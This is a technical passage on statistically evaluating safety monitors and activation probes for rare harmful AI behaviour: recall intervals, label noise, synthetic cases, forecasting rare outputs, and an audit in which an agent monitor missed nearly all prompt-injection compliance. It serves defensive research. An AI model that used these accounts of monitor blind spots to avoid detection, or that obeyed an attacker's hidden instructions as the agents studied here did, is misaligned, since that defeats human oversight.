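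Webber found that intervals based on the normal approximation often contained the true recall less frequently than they should. His recommended method adds half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to the sample counts in each group, then simulates the numbers of relevant documents found and missed. For the monitor, it gives a recall range of roughly 0.24 to 0.93, which is narrower than the exact range but still too wide for most decisions.

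### Sampling more heavily among high scores

Missed harmful conversations are more likely to score just below the threshold than near the bottom of the ranking. The evaluator can therefore read a larger share of the high-scoring conversations, then weight each one they read by the number of conversations it represents.

For example, reviewers could read 1,000 of the 9,000 conversations ranked just below the threshold and 4,000 of the remaining 990,000. Each conversation sampled from the first group then counts as 9, and each from the second as 247.5. If the first sample contains 20 harmful conversations and the second contains none, the estimated number missed is 20 × 9 = 180, and the estimated recall is 0.63.

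The exact interval for the first group is about 110 to 277 missed conversations. If the low-scoring group contains no harmful conversations, recall is between 0.52 and 0.73, compared with 0.21 to 0.98 for the simple random sample of the same size. The upper limit of 0.73 doesn't depend on that assumption, because harmful conversations in the low-scoring group can only reduce recall.

The lower limit on recall depends on how many low-scoring conversations reviewers read. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 4,000 is compatible with about 900 among all 990,000 low-scoring conversations, which would put recall near 0.2. To show that the low-scoring group contains fewer than 100, reviewers would have to read about 36,000 of its conversations without finding a harmful one.

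Suppose the low-scoring group contains 20 harmful conversations. The sample has about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would add 247.5 to the estimated number of missed harmful conversations and reduce the estimated recall from 0.63 to 0.41, when the true value is about 0.60. The evaluator shouldn't discard that conversation, since it is the only direct evidence of harm in the low-scoring group. A second reviewer should check the label. If it is correct, the team should read more of the group and report the estimate with and without the case.

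If a case has a small probability p of being harmful and the evaluator reads it with probability q, it adds roughly p/q to the variance of the estimated number of harmful cases missed. For a fixed number of readings, the total variance is lowest when q is proportional to √p, so a case that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be 10 times as likely to be read.

In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) developed a method for problems in which at most one case in a million belongs to the rare class. It uses importance sampling, which gives some cases a higher chance of being labelled and reweights the results to correct for this, and it updates those chances as labels come in. They prove that the method's estimates converge on the true value and are approximately normal in large samples, but two or three harmful cases are too few for that approximation. *Low-Shot Validation*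 (2021) also uses importance sampling to evaluate classifiers on rare categories.

Using the tested detector's own scores to choose which conversations to read is risky, because kinds of harm it misses will get low scores and therefore large weights. The evaluator can reduce this risk by also reading more of the conversations that a different detector flags or that users have reported, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection.

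### Errors in the labels

As the earlier example of unlabelled traffic showed, harmful cases labelled as harmless distort the measured false-alarm rate. If they make up a share ε of the "harmless" cases, then

measured rate = (1 − ε)F + εR,

where F is the true false-alarm rate and R is recall on the mislabelled cases. Suppose ε is 0.1%. A perfect monitor, which flags every harmful case and no harmless one, would have a measured false-alarm rate of 0.1%. So would a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a true rate of 0.02%, and so would one with a recall of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.09%. A measured rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't tell the evaluator which of these monitors it is.

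The problem gets worse when the threshold is set for a lower measured false-alarm rate. The term εR can't exceed the measured rate, so with ε = 0.001 and a measured rate of 0.02%, R can be at most 0.0002 / 0.001 = 20%. If the mislabelled cases resemble the other harmful ones, even a perfect detector will appear to have a recall of about 20%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.02% requires the share of mislabelled cases to be well below 0.02%.

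Fraud data often contain this kind of error, because evidence of fraud can take weeks to appear. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, studied it in account registrations at Amazon's cloud business. He labelled accounts fraudulent only if the company had identified them by 1 January, although it caught others later. At a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate measured with these labels was 2.9%.

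One remedy is to relabel the highest-scoring "legitimate" accounts as fraudulent until the total matches the known fraud rate. If the tested detector supplies the scores, this removes that detector's false alarms from the count. Tittelfitz proves that, among comparable methods that make the same number of labelling errors, this one gives the lowest estimate of the false-alarm rate and the highest estimate of recall. The next table shows several methods' results when the true rate was 1%. CleanLab is a software package that looks for likely labelling errors, and here it also used the tested detector's scores.

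| Correction | Cloud accounts | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| CleanLab | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Vote among separately trained small models | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tested detector's own scores | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The vote among small models was closest to the truth on both datasets, but on the cloud accounts its estimate was only a fifth of the true rate. On another set of card payments, where 0.18% were fraudulent, hiding 30% of the fraud among the legitimate payments raised the measured false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. That error is small at a rate of 1%, but the hidden fraud made up about 0.05% of the "legitimate" payments, enough to outnumber the real false alarms if the true rate were 0.02%.

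People who check labels should not see the detector's scores. If they check only the flagged cases, they will find the harmful cases mislabelled as harmless that the detector caught but none that it missed, which makes recall look too high.

Mislabelling harmless conversations as harmful matters most in the search for missed cases. If a reviewer made this mistake once in every 5,000 harmless conversations, the sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would produce one "missed" case on average, even if the monitor had missed nothing. We can't expect reviewers to be that accurate on a first reading, so a second person should check every unflagged conversation labelled harmful.

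### Made-up harmful cases

An evaluator with few real harmful cases can make up more, or ask a language model to. The added cases narrow the interval only for recall on made-up cases like them. Suppose a monitor catches 900 of 1,000 made-up cases and 4 of 10 real ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall is 88% to 92% on the made-up cases and 12% to 74% on the real ones. Pooling all the cases would give a recall of 90% with a narrow interval, and would hide the evidence that real cases are harder to catch.

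Made-up cases are good for finding weaknesses. If a monitor misses a realistic request for help with a weapon, that is a weakness however rare such requests are. A tester can change one feature at a time, as Li, Fan and Zhuang did with their banners, to find out what a detector responds to. But made-up cases can't show how common each kind of harm is, so they can't establish overall recall or precision in use.

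Generated examples may also contain accidental clues. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the results relied too much on particular words. It then generated situations before messages, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy. Some clues remained. In later tests, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

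The probes were trained on these made-up messages, but most of the test messages came from people, which makes the test stronger. The probes improved noticeably with the addition of as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data they would be used on. But GPT-4o labelled the test messages too, and the researchers discarded any whose stakes it rated as ambiguous. Real traffic includes such messages, so the probes would probably perform worse on it.

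### Training a probe on a handful of cases

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether a few harmful examples are enough to train a monitor. They trained probes to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained each probe on 1 to 150 positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or all those available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

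Using all the negative examples helped most when positive examples were scarcest. The next table shows the average gain over balanced training for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall gains are in percentage points, measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
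| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |

The benefit didn't clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, using all the negative examples lowered recall by 3.1 points for probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and by 5.9 points for those trained on 50 to 150.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised recall by an average of 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would. Increasing it 10- or 20-fold made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

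"Reliable" in the title is too strong. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the results are averages over repeated random draws, whereas a developer with three examples has only one draw. More importantly, the researchers tested their probes on balanced sets with many labelled positive examples, which a developer with only a handful would not have. The developer could train on all but one example, check whether the probe catches the one left out, and repeat this for each example. But catching 8 of 10 would still give an exact confidence interval for recall of about 44% to 97%, so a few examples may be enough to train a useful probe but too few to show that it works.

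### Forecasting behaviour that no test has found

If a model gives harmless replies to all 1,000 independent test queries, the evaluator can rule out a rate of harmful replies above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Over a billion queries, a rate well below 0.3% could still produce many harmful replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour, which they can do even when no sampled reply shows it. They score each query as −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of queries. The method assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalized Pareto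 distribution.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. On the fitted line, it shrinks by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

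Many unlikely replies can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, and compared their method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

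| Forecast | Tail method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was better at all three, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

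Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and looked for a key word. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the word, but a query in the larger set did. The method forecast this in 75% of those cases.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, so they don't account for attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Even an accurate forecast would only estimate how often a model is likely to produce harmful replies. Measuring how many of those replies a monitor would catch still requires harmful replies to test it on.

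## Choosing between detectors when the measures disagree

Even with plenty of harmful test cases, one detector may have the higher AUC and another the higher average precision. This usually happens because their ROC curves cross. The better choice then depends on which side of the crossing the operator's threshold will fall on.

### Three detectors and six measures

Suppose three detectors score the same million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful.

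- Detector A scores 600 of the harmful cases above every harmless one. It can't recognize the other 400 and scores them like harmless cases.
- Detector B has normal scores in both classes, with equal standard deviations and an AUC of 0.95.
- Detector C separates the classes perfectly, except that 0.05% of harmless cases (about 500) outscore everything else.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
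| AUC | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Average precision | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Recall at a 0.01% false-alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Hits in the top 100 | 100 | 56 | 0 |

A is best on three measures and worst on two. C is best on the other three, yet finds nothing at the strictest thresholds.

### Why the order changes

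On average, half of the harmless cases score above each of the 400 harmful cases that A can't recognize, which lowers A's AUC by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With B, only 5% of the harmless cases score above a harmful case on average, so B has the higher AUC. But that 5% is about 50,000 cases, far more than most teams could read.

B's recall is low at strict thresholds because the tail of its harmful scores is no heavier than that of its harmless scores. The mean harmful score is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean harmless score. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which is 0.76 above the harmful mean, and 22% of harmful cases score above it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and only 8% of harmful cases score above it. A's recall stays at 0.60 because 600 of its harmful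 cases score above any threshold the operator would need.

The 500 misplaced harmless cases lower C's AUC by only 0.0005. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows 999 false alarms, so the operator can lower the threshold past all 500 and catch every harmful case below them. A rate of 0.01% allows only 100, so the threshold has to stay among the 500, where every alarm is false.

Average precision penalizes C much more than AUC does because it divides each false alarm by the number of alarms, as McDermott and colleagues showed. At the k-th harmful case in C's ranking, precision is k / (500 + k), which rises from 1/501 to 2/3 and averages 0.45. A's precision is perfect for its first 600 harmful cases and almost zero for the rest, so its average precision is 0.60. B's precision is 0.58 at a recall of 5%, but falls to 0.21 at 20% and 0.05 at 50%.

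*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that a precision-recall curve starts at the chance that a case with the most extreme score is harmful. This chance depends on the base rate and on how the tails of the two classes compare. It is 1 for A and B, and 0 for C.

The cases C scores highest are therefore its safest, a fault an evaluator can partly correct. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, explain that using a threshold makes sense if the chance of the event never falls as the score rises. Where it does fall, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm gives the wrongly ordered groups the same score. For C, it would tie the 500 harmless cases with the 1,000 harmful ones.

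After this correction, C has a higher average precision than A (0.67 against 0.60). A still has better recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, because C's recall at that rate rises only to 0.20, even if the operator picks among the tied cases at random. The evaluator must fit the correction on separate data, as with a threshold. Reading the 500 cases may help more. If they all came from one automated message, a simple filter would make C perfect.

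### Which detector suits which decision

An operator who blocks cases automatically and can tolerate 100 false alarms should choose A. At that limit, A catches 600 harmful cases, B about 80 and C none.

A review team's choice depends on how many cases it will read. The team finds up to 600 harmful cases with A, while with C it finds none in the first 500 cases and then each of the next 1,000 is harmful. A is ahead until the team has read 1,100 cases, when it would have found 600 harmful ones with either detector. A team that reads 1,500 cases would find all 1,000 harmful ones with C but only 600 with A.

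The detector that does best when misses are weighed against false alarms may not be the best one under a fixed limit on false alarms. At its best threshold, A misses 400 harmful cases and raises no false alarms, while C misses none and raises 500 false alarms. C is better if a miss is worse than 500 / 400 = 1.25 false alarms, which is true of almost any harm worth monitoring for. An operator limited to 100 false alarms should still choose A, unless it can add enough staff to review 400 more.

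No combination of costs and base rates makes B the best of the three, although it has the second-highest AUC. Provost and Fawcett find such detectors by drawing one upper hull over all the ROC curves. A detector whose curve never touches this hull can't have the lowest expected cost under any conditions. B has higher recall than A at false-alarm rates above about 2%, or 20,000 false alarms. If C weren't available, B would be a better choice than A if a miss were worse than about 330 false alarms.

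Provost and Fawcett also show that a mixture of detectors can do better than any one of them. Suppose the operator uses C on a random fifth of the cases, with a threshold low enough to catch all the harmful cases among them, and A on the rest. Recall is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.05% = 0.01%. At that false-alarm rate, A alone has a recall of 0.60 and C alone has a recall of 0.

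### When the measures have to agree

One detector dominates another on the ROC plot if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that a detector dominates on the ROC plot if and only if it dominates on the precision-recall plot.

The proof compares the detectors at equal recall, where they have the same number of hits. The detector with the higher ROC curve reaches that recall with no more false alarms than the other, so its precision is at least as high. The converse also holds, because at equal recall higher precision means fewer false alarms.

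A dominating detector can't have a lower AUC, partial AUC, average precision or number of hits in the top k, or a lower recall at any false-alarm rate. Since the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, this holds at any base rate, provided the kinds of case stay the same.

If two detectors have normal scores of equal variance, their ROC curves never cross, because the one with the higher d′ has the higher recall at every false-alarm rate. Measures that depend only on the ranking can disagree about which detector is better only when the curves differ in shape, as they do when one detector's scores for harmful cases have a heavier tail. Cook and Ramadas compared two classifiers whose curves differ in this way, and one had the higher AUC while the other had the higher precision-recall area.

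Dominance doesn't settle every comparison. Sameni points out that two detectors can have identical ROC curves but different accuracies or F1 scores, for example if they share a threshold but one gives every case a higher score. If each detector used its own best threshold, the dominating detector's F1 score would be at least as high as the other's. Sameni also notes that a detector can dominate overall but be worse on a subgroup, such as one type of harm.

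### What a disagreement usually means

| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AUC, but lower recall within the budget | The detector's lead is at thresholds too loose to use, like B's over A | The false-alarm rate at which the curves cross |
| High recall at 0.1%, but almost none at 0.01% | A few harmless cases outscore nearly everything, as with C | Whether those cases are alike, or mislabelled |
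| Higher average precision, but fewer hits in the top k | The lead comes from ranks that matter little for this k | Hits at several values of k |
| AUCs near 1 for both, but very different recall | AUC is too close to its maximum to separate them | Recall within the budget |
| Higher AUC, but lower F1 at the default threshold | The threshold is in the wrong place | F1 after setting both thresholds on calibration cases |
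| Different order by average precision on two test sets | The base rates differ | Average precision at the base rate in use |
| Higher recall, but also more false alarms | One threshold is looser than the other | Recall at the same measured false-alarm rate |
| Better in every group, but the pooled curves cross | The same score means different things in different groups | Whether the operator can set a threshold for each group |

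*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) describes the problem of AUCs near 1. The paper treats AUC as a robust measure of overall ranking but finds it uninformative for comparing models of very rare events.

Pic and colleagues found false crossings when they compared one physics-based and two AI forecasts of high temperatures at two places. The three curves were in the same order at both places, but two of the four ways of combining the places made them cross. The same could happen to a monitor tested in several languages. If the operator can set a threshold for each language, the separate curves are the right ones to compare. If all languages must share one threshold, the evaluator should apply it to all the cases together, and any crossing in the resulting curves is a real problem.

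### Settling a comparison

The evaluator should choose a primary measure before seeing any results, based on the decision the operator faces. Otherwise, someone who prefers A can report average precision and hits in the top 100, while someone who prefers C can report AUC and recall at 0.1%. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a heart condition, also reports AUC but chooses models mainly by average precision, because a screening tool starts with the highest-scoring cases.

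The next step is to plot both ROC curves with a logarithmic false-alarm axis and find where they cross. The curves of A and C cross at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, so A is better for a budget of 0.01% and C is better for a budget of 0.1%.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of where the curves cross. With 10,000 harmless cases, about five would score above everything else in C's ranking. The exact 95% interval for five cases in 10,000 runs from 0.016% to 0.12%, so the evaluator couldn't be sure that C is better at 0.1%. When both curves are smooth, a wrong choice near the crossing loses little recall because the two recalls are nearly equal there, but here it would lose a lot because C's recall jumps from 0 to 1.

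Finally, the evaluator should test the difference on the primary measure, using the same cases for both detectors. Suppose the test set has only 10 harmful cases, and A catches six and B catches two at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if A's six include both of B's, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 12.5%, so the difference could be due to chance. With 30 harmful cases and the same catch rates, we would expect A alone to catch about 14 and B alone about 3 if their detections are independent. A 14-to-3 split has a p-value of about 1%.

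Measures can also disagree by chance when the true curves don't cross. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) compared how well AUC and the precision-recall area separate classifiers of similar quality, given the random variation in each measure. In the simulations, better classifiers scored every positive case higher by a fixed amount, so the better classifier's true curve always dominated and any disagreement came from sampling. AUC was generally better at separating the classifiers, but the precision-recall area was better for high-quality classifiers of rare outcomes.

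When different measures favor different detectors, the detectors may just be about equally good. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao tested whether monitors with a high AUC also work at a threshold fixed in advance. The audit covers four settings:

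| Setting | Event to detect | Alarm unit |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A user's message is high-stakes | Message |
| LASR | A language model will refuse a request | Request |
| AgentDojo | An AI agent will carry out an attacker's hidden instruction | Ten attempts at one task |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A web-browsing agent will fail its task | Task template |

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible text, a probe that uses the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, using the rank rule that keeps the true false-alarm rate within a budget with 95% confidence. Before analysing results at these thresholds, Gao set a target of at least 0.80 recall at both the 5% and 10% false-alarm budgets.

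None of the monitors met this target. The next table shows the joint monitors' results, with the false-alarm rates measured on the test cases.

| Setting | AUC | False-alarm rate, 5% budget | Recall, 5% budget | False-alarm rate, 10% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 2.3% | 0.74 |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 0.72 | 9.1% | 0.78 |
| AgentDojo | 0.80 | 0% | 0.03 | 20% | 0.58 |
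| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

The monitor in Models Under Pressure had a high AUC but a recall of 0.64, measured at a threshold much stricter than the false-alarm budget required. With only 69 harmless calibration cases, the rule had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the measured false-alarm rate was 0.7% instead of 5%. A detector with normally distributed scores and the same AUC would have a recall of about 0.48 at 0.7% and 0.78 at 5%. The monitor's recall was better than its AUC would suggest at 0.7%, and more calibration cases might have brought it close to the target. The LASR monitor also did better than a detector with normally distributed scores would at its measured false-alarm rate of 2.4%, with a recall of 0.72 against 0.57.

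AUC also understated some differences between monitors. In Models Under Pressure, the joint monitor's AUC was 0.018 higher than the text monitor's, but at the 5% budget it caught 26 percentage points more of the high-stakes messages (95% interval 15 to 43). Part of this gain may come from a looser threshold, since the joint monitor's false-alarm rate was 0.7% and the text monitor's was 0.3%. LASR gives clearer evidence of an improvement, because the joint monitor caught 11 points more than the text monitor while raising about half as many false alarms.

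In Models Under Pressure, the activation probe has a slightly higher AUC than the text monitor (0.945 against 0.940) but a lower recall at the 10% budget (0.65 against 0.67). This apparent reversal probably comes from the thresholds, which gave measured false-alarm rates of 2.0% for the probe and 5.0% for the text monitor. The interval for the difference in recall runs from −15 to +17 points, so the data can't show which monitor is better at that budget.

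### The agent monitor that caught nothing

The audit's largest gap is in the AgentDojo result mentioned earlier, where the monitor, a probe that averages activations over the whole prompt, had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. It also raised no false alarms on the 75 harmless cases, so its threshold was above every score in the test. At the 10% budget, it caught four harmful cases, still with no false alarms.

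The AUC is for single attempts, though, while the recall is for groups of ten. A group needs a higher threshold because it has more chances to raise a false alarm. Gao reran the analysis with different numbers of attempts, resetting the thresholds each time. The text monitor's recall at the 5% budget was 36% with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. Gao chose ten attempts to represent a system that retries its tasks, so the ten-attempt result doesn't apply to an agent that tries once.

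The groups also overlap, because 31 cases include both harmful and harmless attempts and count once in each group. Gao labels the AgentDojo result as having insufficient support because it has only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the planned minimum of 40. The test also covers only one model, one kind of attack and four groups of tasks. At the 5% budget, all the harmful cases that the monitors caught involved the messaging program Slack.

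The monitors in AgentDojo's main comparison read the activations at the last token instead of averaging them. Their AUCs over whole cases were about 0.80, and at the 5% budget they caught one or two of the 38. At the 10% budget they caught more than half, but their false-alarm rates were 19% and 20%. A better ranking alone might not have fixed this, because the harmless test cases differed from the calibration cases.

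### A lower AUC with higher recall

In LASR, Gao also changed the activation probe's training to maximize partial AUC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 0.778 to 0.811. The measured false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so a looser threshold can't explain the gain in recall. A developer choosing by AUC would have kept the original probe, which catches fewer refusals and raises more false alarms.

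Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known when the experiment was run. A separate version trained for the 5% budget lowered recall from 0.719 to 0.574. For the 10% budget, the published rates are consistent with catching 398 of the 491 refusals instead of 382. By the paired test, a net gain of 16 would be significant at the 5% level only if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 67 refusals, and Gao doesn't report how many they disagreed on.
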